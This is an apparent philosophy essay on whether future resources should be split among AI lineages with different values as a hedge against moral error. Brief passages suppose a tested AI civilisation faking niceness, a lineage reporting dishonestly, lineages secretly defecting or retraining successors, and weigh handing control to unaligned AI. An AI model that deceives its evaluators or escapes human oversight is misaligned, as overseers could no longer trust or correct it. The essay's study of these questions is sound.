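In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs, meaning AIs that don't share human preferences, would make good successors to humanity. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* summarises his main thought experiment. People simulate evolution until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. They then test whether the civilisation is "nice" and, if so, give it control of the real world. A nice civilisation would be willing to do the same for others in its own simulations. The golden rule supports the handover, because people would want the same treatment if they were the ones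 being simulated.

Christiano had already discussed the golden rule in a 2014 blog post, *The golden rule*. He connected it with his view that creating people can be good, since he would give their preference for existing the same weight as his own. He acknowledged that it is unclear how to count the preferences of people who don't exist.

On Christiano's approach, a successor's art, pleasures and family life could be quite unlike ours, as long as the successor would cooperate with others as we would want them to cooperate with us. This condition would exclude a paperclip maximiser that would never hand over anything. However, niceness is hard to define exactly, and a simulated civilisation that suspected it was being tested could pretend to be nice. Christiano still preferred to build an aligned AI first, because people could then take more time to think before making an irreversible choice.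 He saw a good unaligned successor as a fallback if alignment proved too difficult.

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, named after an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips, Carlsmith argues that human values already include concern for what beings with different values want. If someone woke up among aliens and was strong enough to kill them all, the aliens' wish to live would be a reason not to. Carlsmith doesn't go as far as preference utilitarianism, the view that only the satisfaction of preferences matters, partly because that view would also have to count the preferences of sadists.

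Carlsmith separates having different values from behaving badly by imagining a group of humans who like paperclips. They obey the law, treat their neighbours kindly and spend their money on boxes of paperclips, which they stack in their garages. Most people would leave them alone, as they would a stamp collector. Suppose the group then grows rich by honest means, until it controls most of the future's resources. Nobody has died, and everyone else still has plenty of room for their own projects, but most of the galaxies will become paperclips.

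Carlsmith thinks this would be "a catastrophic waste of potential", though very different from a future in which the paperclip lovers killed everyone to get their way. Applied to AI lineages, Carlsmith's niceness would mean tolerating the peaceful ones and helping them when that takes few resources, whether they want paperclips or something more appealing. It would not extend to lineages that want to murder, torture or keep slaves who suffer. Carlsmith is also unusually open to extending this niceness to AIs that may not be conscious.

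Carlsmith also thinks that tolerance should extend beyond our own species. Yudkowsky once proposed that a superintelligence should do what all living humans would want after idealised reflection, to the extent that they would want the same things. He wanted to include everybody, not just the programmers, partly out of fairness and partly to avoid being a jerk. Carlsmith argues that the same reasons would probably apply to AIs with very different values, if such AIs were already living among us and mattered morally. If we excluded them because their values would make the future worse by our standards, we would have the same reason to exclude many humans.

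Niceness gives the AIs a claim to be treated well, but it isn't a hedge against moral error, because someone completely certain about what is good would have as much reason to respect that claim. Niceness also applies most clearly to lineages that already exist, so unless one accepts Christiano's view about preferences for coming into existence, it gives little reason to build a dozen alien lineages. Being nice to a lineage doesn't usually require giving it half the universe. If a single galaxy would satisfy most of what it wants, Ana could be generous to it while giving up very little of what else she values.

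### Does it matter what makes a mind happy?

Some people may care about satisfaction itself, whatever causes it. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett compares a human who wants a luxury wristwatch with an AI that wants to make a paperclip, and he doesn't consider either goal much nobler. If the AI is conscious and takes satisfaction in its work, then by utilitarian standards its satisfaction counts as much as the human's. A civilisation of happy paperclip makers could therefore be very valuable, even though paperclips have no value.

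Christiano was more doubtful, warning in a passage Barnett quotes that unaligned AIs might turn out less like our children than like an automated PepsiCo, spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. Barnett answers that AIs with such goals could still be conscious. He suspects that consciousness arises naturally in sufficiently complex minds, and points out that many people think octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. He also expects unaligned AIs to pick up many human concepts of value from their training data.

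Barnett adds that humans are not especially good at promoting total happiness. Few are total utilitarians, and most would spend new wealth on themselves and their families. Many would rather preserve wild nature than replace it with computers full of happy minds. He concludes that, for a total utilitarian, the value of research on aligning AI with human preferences is very uncertain and plausibly close to neutral, though he thinks the research is clearly valuable for the people alive today. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, he argues more generally that being made of silicon or produced by deep learning is not a good reason to treat an AI worse than a person.

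Barnett's argument works for total utilitarians who are realists, and also for a subjectivist whose idealised values are utilitarian. For that subjectivist, v could be fairly high for any lineage with satisfied, conscious members. Lineages without conscious experience would add no value, unless the subjectivist cared about satisfied preferences as well as experiences.

The size of v depends on how much happiness a lineage produces as a side effect. A lineage that wanted happiness would design its computers to run as many happy minds as possible. A lineage that wanted paperclips would run only as many minds as its factories needed, and would replace them with machines that felt nothing if these were cheaper. If the first lineage got a hundred times as much happiness from each galaxy, v would be 0.01 for the second. Barnett could reply that most humans wouldn't aim at total happiness either,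 so a future under human control might score almost as badly. That would narrow the gap between the human and AI futures, but it wouldn't make either of them good.

The side effects could also be bad. As one reader pointed out, AIs would probably spend far more time producing things than enjoying the results. If fear or stress made them work better, an industrious civilisation might contain more misery than satisfaction, which would make v negative.

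Another reader argued that even total utilitarians should want humans to stay in control for now, since humans could hand over the universe later if that proved to be a good idea. Barnett replied that waiting isn't neutral, because today's humans will die and be replaced in any case, so the choice is between new humans and AIs. Waiting is useful to total utilitarians only if they expect future humans to choose well by utilitarian standards, which is doubtful if most of those humans are not utilitarians.

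Barnett directly prefers that satisfied minds exist, and someone confident in that preference has little need to hedge against moral error. They might still be unsure which AIs are conscious. Spreading resources over several equally promising designs would then hedge against a factual error rather than a moral one, by reducing the risk of a universe without conscious minds. If value is linear, it would again leave expected value unchanged.

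### Letting descendants change

People could also accept alien values because they don't think the future must share their own. The economist Robin Hanson thinks that those who warn about AI often want too much control over the values of later generations. His challenge, as Carlsmith summarises it, is that human descendants may also end up with values very different from ours.

In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz recounts an exchange on the subject between Hanson and Grace. Hanson thinks that people's values adapt to their circumstances. Farming societies adopted values such as obedience and respect for hierarchy, and as people have grown richer, they have partly returned to the values of foragers. Many now obey a boss at work but enjoy art, travel and sexual freedom in their free time. Hanson's most confident prediction is that our descendants will also adapt to their circumstances.

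Grace likes broccoli and would not mind coming to like some other food instead, but she would not want to lose the underlying value of having food she likes. When Hanson asked for an example of a worrying change, she suggested AIs that just want to make a profit, and he answered that people already want to make profits.

Under Grace's distinction, an alien lineage that enjoyed patterns of radio waves instead of music would have changed what it enjoys but kept the underlying value of enjoyment. A lineage that no longer cared whether anyone enjoyed anything would have lost something Grace would want to keep. Someone who agreed with her would accept the first lineage and reject the second, but someone who wanted descendants to be free to choose any values might accept both.

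People who welcome changes in values often say they are glad not to have the values of their distant ancestors. Under subjectivism, this is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are judging the changes by the values those changes produced. Almost any generation would approve of how it came to have its values. The ancestors might have been horrified, and they could have been right by their own standards.

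A more modest reply is that AI values should be compared with what would happen otherwise. Forethought considers the worry that AIs pursuing the good would create a future alien to human values. Part of its answer is that values will shift dramatically over long periods anyway, and that the future is likely to fall far short of the best possible one by default. Suppose that, by Ana's standards, human descendants would achieve 0.3 of the possible value and an AI lineage would achieve 0.25. By giving the future to the AIs, she would then lose 0.05, not the 0.75 that separates their future from a perfect one. But if Ana can influence how much values shift, she may not have to accept either future.

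For anyone who wants later generations to be free to change, the main danger is a lineage that fixes its values forever. A single lineage could stay open to change, so this preference doesn't necessarily favour having several. It favours several if people specifically want values to keep adapting, as Hanson expects them to, because a lineage without competitors would be under little pressure to adapt. This too is a direct preference about how values should develop, and it becomes a hedge only if people want change because their present values may be mistaken.

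### Variety for its own sake

Yudkowsky thinks that people who hope for a strange and wonderful universe often forget that this hope is one of their own values. A paperclip maximiser has no such hope, and the universe won't become wonderful unless minds with some power over it want it to. But if Ana's idealised values favour variety, a subjectivist can count variety as good without further justification.

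A single lineage that shared Ana's love of variety could create many kinds of life, just as one lineage could satisfy MacAskill's saturation view. Ana has a reason to want several lineages only if she cares where the variety comes from. If she wants civilisations that really disagree, and that nobody designed to be different, a single lineage can't provide them.

A simple model shows how different the other lineages could be before Ana would rather do without them. Suppose she values each independent civilisation in proportion to the square root of its share of resources, and values an alien civilisation at a fraction *w* of one that has the same share and shares her values. One civilisation that shares her values and holds all the resources is worth 1. If it splits them equally with eleven alien civilisations, the total is √(1/12) × (1 + 11*w*). When *w* is 0.5, the total is about 1.88,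 so Ana does much better with the mixture even though she has no doubts about her own values. When *w* is zero, it is about 0.29. The mixture is better for her as long as *w* is above roughly 0.22.

Variety can therefore justify sharing resources with lineages that Ana would give only a quarter of the credit she gives her own, but not with lineages whose products she does not value at all. Few people who love variety want a mix of staples, thumbtacks and paperclips. Yudkowsky's list of what most people would want from a strange future includes conscious beings who enjoy their experiences, learn, make discoveries and choose freely. A lineage of such beings could still be very alien in its art, its friendships and its sense of what is worth discovering.

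The lineages also have to leave one another alone. A lineage that cares nothing for variety can still add to it by being different, but if it is strong enough, it may take over the others and end the variety. Carlsmith argues that, even among many powerful AIs, goodness needs enough power behind it to protect it, though not dictatorial power. If Ana wants the variety to last, she has to care about how the lineages treat one another and how evenly power is spread among them, as well as how interesting they are.

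## What is there to hedge if there is no moral truth?

So far, Ana has judged alien lineages by her idealised values, as if she had a definite set of them. Hedging makes sense only if she is also unsure what they are and there is a fact she could get wrong. Fire insurance makes sense because a house may or may not burn down. Realists can say Ana may be missing a moral fact. Anti-realists have to find something else she could be wrong about, and some can't.

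### Mistakes about one's own values

Subjectivists who appeal to idealised values have the easiest answer, because Ana can be wrong about what she would value after reflection. She may back a cause only because her friends do, and would drop it if she noticed. She may accept a principle until someone shows her what it implies.

*Value uncertainty*, a post on LessWrong, separates this doubt from doubts about what a person values now, what they would value with better information and what they will value later. Someone may hate refried beans only because they look like sewage, and change their mind after one taste. These doubts overlap, but a person can have one without another. Ana might predict that old age will make her care less about strangers, without thinking that her older self will see more clearly. A lineage that suited her future values would then hedge against that change, but not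 against the first doubt.

Once Ana has probabilities for the possible results of her reflection, the earlier arithmetic applies. If value is linear, giving all the galaxies to the lineage that fits the most likely result is, on average, at least as good as splitting them.

Ana could do even better by finding out where her reflection would end. For a subjectivist, a moral question is largely a question about somebody's psychology, so an AI that knew her well might be able to predict the answer. A single lineage that discovered the answer and acted on it would achieve a value close to 1. Ana needs the hedge mainly if the decision can't wait or if she can't trust one lineage to report the answer honestly.

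Some anti-realists think that moral uncertainty fits their view better than it fits confident realism. They take realism to predict that careful reasoners would end up with the same moral views. Someone who has seen enough to be confident of that agreement would usually also have a good idea what those views are. So a person who is still very unsure about ethics has probably not seen enough to be confident that careful reasoners would agree.

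This argument doesn't refute confident realists, because someone can be sure that a question has an answer without knowing what it is. A mathematician can be certain, for example, that the trillion-trillionth digit of pi has a definite value without knowing that value. However, the mathematician knows what determines the digit, while realists disagree about what determines the moral facts. Realists who don't expect careful reasoners to agree can also reject the jigsaw comparison. But if the argument is even partly right, people who favour the hedge because they are very unsure about values should also take anti-realism seriously.

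### What could an expressivist be unsure about?

Michael Smith's *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2002) poses a problem for expressivists who take moral judgements to express desires. A moral judgement has degrees of certainty (how confident Ana is that the copies would be bad), importance (how bad she thinks they would be) and stability (how well her confidence would survive new information). A desire seems to have only strength and stability, and its strength could represent certainty or importance, but not both.

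How certain someone is that an act is wrong can vary separately from how wrong they think it is. *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude* (Bykvist and Olson, 2012) gives the example of a person who is highly certain that not paying taxes is a minor wrong, but much less confident that eating factory-farmed chicken is a major one.

Anyone who wants to hedge has to distinguish certainty from importance. Suppose all we know is that Ana's disapproval of the copies has a strength of 1. She might be certain that they would be slightly bad. Or she might think they have a 1 in 10 chance of being ten times as bad as that, and a 9 in 10 chance of not being bad at all. The expected badness is the same in both cases, but only the second involves a risk to hedge against.

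Stability can't substitute for certainty. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe someone who swings between strong moral opinions depending on which newspaper she reads. She is very certain each day, but her certainty isn't stable.

Expressivists could also try adding a second layer of desire. To judge that keeping promises is right would be to desire to desire to keep them. The strength of the outer desire would be how certain you are, and the strength of the inner desire would be how important you think keeping promises is. But nobody has explained why the two shouldn't be swapped. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also imagine a demon who will harm your family unless you desire to keep your promises. You would then strongly desire to have that desire, even if you had no idea whether keeping promises was right.

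Lenman (2003) offers a more promising reply in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*. When he wonders whether something is wrong, he is wondering what attitude an improved version of himself would take to it, perhaps one who was very clever and knew all the facts. His certainty is his confidence that this improved self would want him to act in a certain way, and importance is how strongly the improved self would want it. For example, Lenman is quite sure that his improved self would like him to give up smoking, but he has no idea whether his improved self thinks it is high time he got married.

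MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that this is uncertainty about the wrong thing. Ana could know what a clever and fully informed Ana would want, yet still wonder whether that Ana would be right. The philosopher Michael Ridge tried to account for this remaining doubt by making certainty depend partly on how strongly a person wants to follow their ideal adviser, compared with their other desires. But then falling in love would make someone less certain about morality, just because they now wanted something else very much. Measuring that desire on its own avoids this problem, but depression, which weakens most desires, would then weaken moral certainty too.

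Sepielli's solution borrows an attitude that the philosopher Mark Schroeder calls "being for". On this account, to think that murder is wrong is to be for blaming people for murder. How strongly Ana is for blaming them represents her certainty, and how much blame she is for represents importance. She can therefore be strongly for mild blame, or weakly for severe blame. Schroeder introduced this structure to solve the Frege–Geach problem, which is to explain what moral words mean inside longer sentences, such as "murder is not wrong", if those words express attitudes. Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, argues that any version of non-cognitivism with a chance of solving that problem can also solve Smith's.

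Bykvist and Olson raise the problem of depression again, since a listless person may be less strongly in favor of praising charity work without being any less sure that it is right. They also doubt that being in favor of something has a natural maximum, as certainty does at a probability of 1, because however much someone wants something, they could want it more.

Sepielli sets the maximum by comparison with a trivial truth. Ana must be fully certain that the copies either are or aren't wrong, so she must be fully for "blaming or not blaming" the people who make them. If she is nearly certain that the copies are wrong, she must be more strongly for "blaming or not blaming" than for blaming. Bykvist and Olson find this absurd, and ask how anyone could be more for a tautology than for being happy.

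*Quasi-realism and normative certitude* surveys several attempts to answer Smith and reports that critics have judged them all inadequate. In a newer proposal, Ridge argues that expressivists can say exactly what everybody else says about certainty. *Attitudinal Ambivalence* looks for the missing structure in Spinoza's idea of vacillation, where a person loves and hates the same thing at once.

Defenders of the hedge don't need to wait for expressivists to settle how to explain moral uncertainty. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out that leading expressivists agree that people can be more or less certain about fundamental moral questions, and that a good theory has to explain how. If no expressivist theory can explain it, that is a reason to reject expressivism rather than to stop hedging. If one can, its explanation matters because it determines what the uncertainty is about. If Lenman is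 right, an expressivist is uncertain about what an improved self would want, which is very similar to a subjectivist's uncertainty.

### Can your deepest convictions be mistaken?

Many expressivists are quasi-realists, who want to keep everyday talk of moral truth and error without accepting independent moral facts. When Ana says "I think the copies would be bad, but I might be wrong", quasi-realists usually take her to be worrying that she would change her mind if she improved in some way, such as by knowing more or thinking more clearly.

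In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, Egan (2007) accepts that this explains most of our worries about moral error. The exception is a conviction so stable that no improvement would change it. If being wrong means that an improvement would change your mind, such a conviction can't be wrong. But someone else might have an equally stable conviction that conflicts with Ana's, and Ana will judge that person mistaken. Quasi-realism therefore implies that each of us can say, in Egan's words, "I can't be fundamentally wrong about morality, though others can."

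Egan's result would narrow the quasi-realist's hedge. Suppose human reflection, however good, always leads people to neglect some kind of mind that matters enormously. A realist can take this possibility seriously and reserve a few galaxies for a lineage that started from very different intuitions. If Egan is right, a quasi-realist can't coherently fear that all her improved selves would share such a mistake, so she can hedge only against errors that some improvement would correct.

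Egan's argument also makes it harder for planners to agree on which errors to hedge against. Two planners with different stable convictions could each regard the other's lineage as fundamentally mistaken and their own as safe. *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (2015) defends quasi-realism against Egan. If that defence succeeds, expressivists can hedge against the same errors as realists.

### Error theory leaves nothing to insure

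If there are no moral facts, as error theorists think, no lineage can have the right values. So p is zero for every lineage, and adding more lineages doesn't raise the chance that at least one has the right values. A planner who backed a single lineage would not have made a moral mistake either. The only moral error left is believing in moral facts, and dividing galaxies among lineages that believe in different moral facts can't insure against that error, because they all make it.

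Error theorists still want things, and may be unsure what they would want after reflection. *Value uncertainty* suggests that this question should matter to people who reject morality but accept some other standard for what they should do. An error theorist who thinks it would be irrational to frustrate the preferences she would have after reflection can hedge just as a subjectivist does, although she won't call the result morally good. Someone who rejects all such standards, including those of rationality, has no grounds for calling a bad bet a mistake. People who give error theory only some probability still have reason to hedge in case it is false.

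### Unsure of the answer, or no answer to be unsure of

Subjectivists and expressivists like Lenman both assume that Ana's reflection would lead her to one particular set of values. But the values she reaches might depend on the order in which she meets different arguments and experiences. If she reads about the misery of factory farms first, she may come to think that only happiness and suffering matter. If she first spends ten years among people with very different ways of life, she may become devoted to variety. Suppose whichever experience came first would shape how she responded to the other, so that the order would still affect her values after she had had both.

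In that case her idealised values are indeterminate, meaning that no fact about her picks out one set rather than another. Her values are like a coin that nobody has tossed, rather than one that has been tossed and covered, because there is no result for her to be unsure about, however long she thinks.

Defining the ideal reflection more carefully might not help. Giving Ana all the facts would correct her factual mistakes, but it wouldn't settle how she should weigh happiness against variety, or how far she should trust a neat theory over a strong intuition. She could use the method of reflection she now prefers. But she may be torn between methods, and she would be treating her current preference as beyond criticism, even if following the method meant giving up what she loves most. She could instead use the method her ideal self would choose, but she would first need a method to identify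 that self.

It also isn't enough that the person approves of the method afterwards. Someone who brainwashed Ana into loving paperclips could easily make her grateful for it. A realist can say that a good method is one that tends to find the moral truth, but a subjectivist can't, because the method itself is supposed to determine what is good for Ana.

Some moral questions may still have settled answers even if others do not. Hardly any plausible way of reflecting would lead Ana to fill galaxies with bricks or torture animals for fun, so both would be mistakes by her standards even if the choice between happiness and variety has no settled answer. Many ordinary ideas, such as baldness, are vague in this way. Some people are definitely bald even though there is no exact number of hairs at which a person becomes bald.

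### One person, three outcomes

Suppose Ana could reach any of three views after reflection. She might care only about how good lives feel, and so not object to the copies. She might care most about variety, and think that near-duplicates add very little. Or she might care most about freedom, and want minds that choose their own way of life.

Three lineages each develop human values in one of these directions. Every outcome gives full marks to a galaxy run by the matching lineage, and 0.4 to a galaxy run by either of the others, since all three produce lives that are fairly happy, varied and free. If value is linear, these are the scores for several ways of dividing the galaxies:

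| Who holds the galaxies | If happiness is the standard | If variety is the standard | If freedom is the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The happiness lineage alone | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| All three, with a third each | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| All three and a paperclip lineage, with a quarter each | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| One lineage that blends the three ideals | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Suppose first that Ana's reflection would definitely end in one of these places, and she thinks each is equally likely. The happiness lineage alone has an expected value of 0.6, and the three-way split guarantees 0.6. The split is a real hedge, though it only reduces risk. With diminishing returns, it would also raise expected value slightly. If value were the square root of each score, the single lineage would average about 0.755 and the split would give about 0.775. Finding out where her reflection ends before choosing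 a lineage would still be much better, because it would guarantee a value of 1.

Now suppose that the value Ana ends up with depends on the order of the arguments. The table stays the same, but there are no longer any probabilities of being right to use in averaging its columns. Perhaps 60% of the possible orders lead to happiness, 30% to variety and 10% to freedom, but nothing makes the most common outcome the correct one. Ana could still use these percentages as weights, but she would then be deciding how much each outcome should count.

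She will in fact follow one order, so she could try to predict which and build the lineage that her later self will like. If she ended up caring most about variety, she would think the three-way split had wasted 0.4. With a different reading list, she would have cared most about happiness and thought the same of the split, and either conclusion would feel to her like a discovery. Some people give weight to what they will later value simply because they will value it, while others see no reason to defer to a future self whose views depend on a reading list.

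MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss a rule for moral theories that can't rank every pair of options, such as becoming an excellent clarinettist and becoming an excellent philosopher. Under this rule, one option is more appropriate than another only if it has greater expected value on every coherent way of filling in the missing rankings. Ana can apply the rule to her related problem by treating each outcome of her reflection as one way of filling in the gaps. The split among the three lineages then beats the split that includes paperclips, because it scores higher in every column. Adding a lineage can therefore be a clear mistake even when her values are partly indeterminate.

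But neither the happiness lineage alone nor the three-way split is better in every column. The single lineage does better in the happiness column, and the split does better in the other two. No column is the right one, so if Ana chooses the split, she is compromising among the people she could become rather than protecting herself against having picked the wrong column.

The same table could describe three people who had finished reflecting, one devoted to happiness, one to variety and one to freedom. None of them would be unsure, so an equal split would again be a compromise. *Value uncertainty* describes a similar conflict inside one person, Dana, who values both maximising welfare and absolutely respecting people's rights. Dana would be mistaken to try to find out which she really values, because she values both. Any weights she gives them should reflect how much each matters to her rather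 than how likely each is to be true.

A compromise doesn't require several lineages, either. The last row of the table describes one lineage that makes every galaxy fairly happy, varied and free. It beats the three-way split in every column, so Ana should prefer it if somebody can build it. Separate lineages would be the better compromise if the ideals combined so badly that a blended galaxy scored below 0.6 by each standard. They might also be safer if a single lineage was likely to drift towards one ideal and drop the others.

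### Human values, developed in different directions

For an anti-realist, a lineage is useful if it might arrive at values that the people who set the standard could come to hold through good reflection. A realist has some reason to include a lineage whose values no human would ever reach, since the moral truth might be that strange. A subjectivist like Ana has no such reason, because such a lineage can't turn out to be right about what is good in her sense.

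Developers who wanted this kind of diversity could start several lineages from much the same human values and vary how each one reflects. One might put more trust in strong intuitions and another in simple principles. They could consider the same arguments in different orders, and some could reflect alone while others argued with people.

How widely AI values should differ depends on how settled the planner's own values are. An anti-realist planner can firmly oppose torture while accepting that some possible mind, reasoning just as well, would not. That mind's disagreement doesn't show that she has made a mistake, so she has no reason to give it a few galaxies as insurance. But she may have no firm view on whether it is good to create extra happy lives. On that question, she loses little by letting AI lineages go in different directions, and may gain a lot if further reflection would lead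 her to a definite answer that she can't yet see.

Three lineages covered every outcome in the example, but real reflection could leave so many free parameters that no planner could build a lineage for every outcome. A dozen lineages would then be worth having only if a near miss still had substantial value, as the example assumed by scoring it 0.4. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, a near miss might have almost none.

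## Which positions in between give the hedge force?

A planner needs only one good lineage if every careful mind would reach the same values, and has no moral error to hedge against if nothing could make a lineage's values right. Many views about ethics lie between these extremes. Under some of them, diversity protects against moral error, while others recommend diversity for reasons that have little to do with error.

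### Does being an agent settle what is good?

Constructivists think there are moral truths, but that these depend on the standpoint of somebody who is deciding what to do. On their view, a moral claim is true if it follows from that standpoint. They disagree about how much follows from that standpoint alone.

Christine Korsgaard, who builds on the ideas of Immanuel Kant, argues that rational agents must value humanity, by which she means the capacity to reason and choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) sets out her argument. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. Camille, for example, values herself as an artist, a French citizen and Auguste's lover, and these roles guide her choices. But she can question each role, so none of them binds her until she endorses it. When she endorses one, she treats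 her own capacity to reason and choose as something that can make a goal worth pursuing. Korsgaard argues that Camille must therefore value this capacity in herself and, to be consistent, in everyone else who has it. On her view, a Mafioso fails as a rational agent because he can't justify his conduct by principles that everybody could adopt.

If the argument works, it applies to any AI lineage that reflects and chooses. A lineage that manipulated others would be making a mistake even if manipulation suited its goals, and it could discover the mistake by reasoning, without help from lineages with other values. The planner would then want spare lineages only in case some reasoned badly.

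Critics object that something can be a condition of value without being valuable. A medicine has value only because a disease exists, but the disease isn't valuable. Korsgaard replies that some principles are part of being an agent, as giving shelter is part of being a house. But a very powerful lineage might not mind being a poor example of an agent, just as it might not mind falling short of Smith's ideal.

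Korsgaard's principle also leaves many questions unanswered. Two lineages could respect every other agent and still disagree about whether to fill an empty galaxy with copies of a single happy mind. Under Kantian constructivism, diversity would not hedge against error on that question if it has no correct answer, and it may not have one. The theory would help the planner mainly because lineages that accepted it would keep their promises.

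### Caligula's starting point

Street defends a constructivism closer to David Hume. As Walden explains in *Practical Reason Not as Such* (2018), Street thinks almost nothing follows from being an agent. What someone has reason to do depends on the values they happen to start with. If a person doesn't care about the suffering of others, and can remain indifferent without incoherence, then on Street's view there is no ground for saying they have a reason to relieve it.

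The standard test case is Allan Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula, an emperor who wants above all to torture people. He knows all the facts, and none of his other values conflicts with his cruelty. A Kantian has to find a mistake in his reasoning. Street accepts that Caligula makes no mistake and has reason to torture, though everyone else has excellent reasons to stop him.

A planner who agrees with Street has no reason to give a galaxy to an AI Caligula as insurance against moral error, because its lineage can be right about what follows from its own values but not about what follows from hers. She can still misjudge what her own values imply, so she can hedge as a subjectivist would, with lineages that start from values close to hers but reason differently.

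Walden thinks the dispute overlooks features of agents that are neither universal nor personal. When Igor arrives at a museum and finds a row of people, he sees it as a queue, so he joins the end without weighing the advantages of pushing in. Walden compares such habits to English grammar, which shapes what people say without dictating it, and which nobody can simply decide to drop. He argues that such shared habits help determine which judgements about reasons are correct for a person.

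AI lineages that learned from human writing might share much of this moral grammar and still have different goals, so they would agree about some things and disagree about others. This partial agreement gives diversity a role it doesn't have in Korsgaard's world or in Caligula's.

### Trading over moral differences

People who disagree about ethics can sometimes make a deal that improves the world by both their standards. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and doesn't think animals matter. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice for what they see as a larger moral gain.

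Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in moral views. It can work even when two people want opposite things. For example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that opposes gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that supports it. Since the donations would roughly cancel out, both would rather give the money to Oxfam, which they also like. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc 2025) gives a formal account of how such deals turn contests with a winner and a loser into exchanges that benefit both sides.

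*Convergence and Compromise*, by Forethought's MacAskill and Moorhouse, applies the idea to galaxies. Suppose most people have common-sense values, while a smaller group are total utilitarians. Much as in the auction, the majority could keep the Milky Way for the utopia they want and leave the remaining galaxies to the utilitarians. Both groups would get nearly the best future they can imagine.

This division hedges against moral error. Suppose a planner thinks each view is equally likely to be right, and that a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way alone is worth 0.99 of the best possible future by common-sense standards. The utilitarians lose only one galaxy out of billions, so the planner gets at least 0.99 whichever view is right. If each view would give no value to a future that the other controlled completely, backing one lineage would have an expected value of only about 0.5. A single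 lineage that took both views seriously could divide the galaxies in the same way, but a lineage devoted to just one of them would have no reason to.

Some deals don't require a division. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine people who care only about bliss agreeing with others who care mainly about wisdom to create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. They call the result a hybrid good.

### Lineages that want everything

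Trade helps much less when two lineages have linear, incompatible values. Neither will give up distant galaxies for little in return, because each additional galaxy matters as much to it as the last.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers one person who wants pleasure and another who wants freedom, each with a galaxy. If each uses their own galaxy for what they want, each gets half of the maximum they could get from both galaxies. Using both galaxies for a perfect hybrid, with almost as much pleasure and almost as much freedom as possible, could at most double what each gets. But such a hybrid may not exist. If the most pleasure comes from one very particular arrangement of matter and the most freedom from another, a mixture could give each person less than half of that maximum, in which case they would do better to stay separate.

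Similar values don't necessarily make a deal easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe Annie and Bob, who both think worship is what matters but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob could each probably gain more from a deal with Claudia than with each other, because no act of worship can honour both gods. Two AI lineages that both wanted to maximise happiness, but had slightly different ideas of it, could be in the same position.

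With a hundred lineages, the possible gain is a hundredfold, but a perfect hybrid would have to be nearly ideal by a hundred different standards. Large groups don't need a nearly perfect hybrid, though.

### When will lineages pay for a shared good?

Lineages with different aims can still gain by jointly funding a good they all value a little, as in the earlier deal among twelve lineages. In that deal, a lineage got 1 from each unit it spent on its private aims and *m* from each unit anyone spent on the shared good.

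If N lineages each put their one unit into the shared good, each gets N × m instead of 1, so the deal is worth making only if

N ≥ 1/m

The lineages break even at exactly 1/m, and they all gain above it. For twelve lineages, m has to be at least 1/12, or about 0.08.

In its piece on moral diversity, Forethought guesses that m could lie anywhere between 1 in a million and 1, with each tenfold range equally likely. That makes it possible to estimate how often a group would be large enough:

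| Number of lineages | Smallest m for which the deal works | Chance that m is at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 12 | 0.083 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 100% |

If the threshold is met and the shared good is what really matters, the lineages could produce all the value there is even if their private aims are worthless. Every lineage can be mostly wrong about what matters, whereas the rare-actor model requires at least one actor with the right values.

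Partial convergence therefore gives the hedge more force than any form of constructivism does. But a dozen lineages would probably be too few, because on Forethought's guess about m, they would reach the threshold less than a fifth of the time.

Even then, the lineages would need a way to make one another contribute. With twelve lineages and an m of 0.1, each gets 1.2 if all contribute. A lineage that secretly keeps its unit gets 2.1, with 1 from its private aims and 1.1 from the others' contributions. Every lineage has the same incentive, and if three do this, the other nine get only 0.9 each, less than if they had never made the deal.

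The lineages could sign a contract that takes effect only if everyone joins, but then a single refusal would block it. If eleven signatures were enough, each lineage would hope to be the one that didn't have to sign. Forethought adds that people might change their own values to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. An AI lineage could do this by training its successors differently. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can solve these problems in large groups, and currently favours a government that can tax people to fund the goods they vote for. Twelve lineages could agree unanimously more easily than a million could, but they are also much less likely to reach the threshold.

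The resources also have to be spread fairly evenly. A lineage that held half of them would pledge its whole share only if m was at least 0.5.

Some preferences don't respond to such a deal. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good each dollar would do. Lineages with preferences like these would spend no more on a shared good if others promised to match their spending.

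A group could also agree on the wrong thing. Forethought's examples include punishing wrongdoers excessively and leaving vast regions of space as nature reserves. Ord thinks moral trade is unlikely to make the world worse by the standards of the correct moral view, because people's views probably cluster somewhere near it. Whether the views of AI lineages would also cluster near it depends on whether training has any connection with moral truth, which is the question Street's dilemma raises.

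### Threats

Moral trade can also reward bad behaviour. Ord points out that someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay them to stop. Ord doesn't expect this to make trade harmful overall, since people would stop making offers if they saw that those offers were making things worse.

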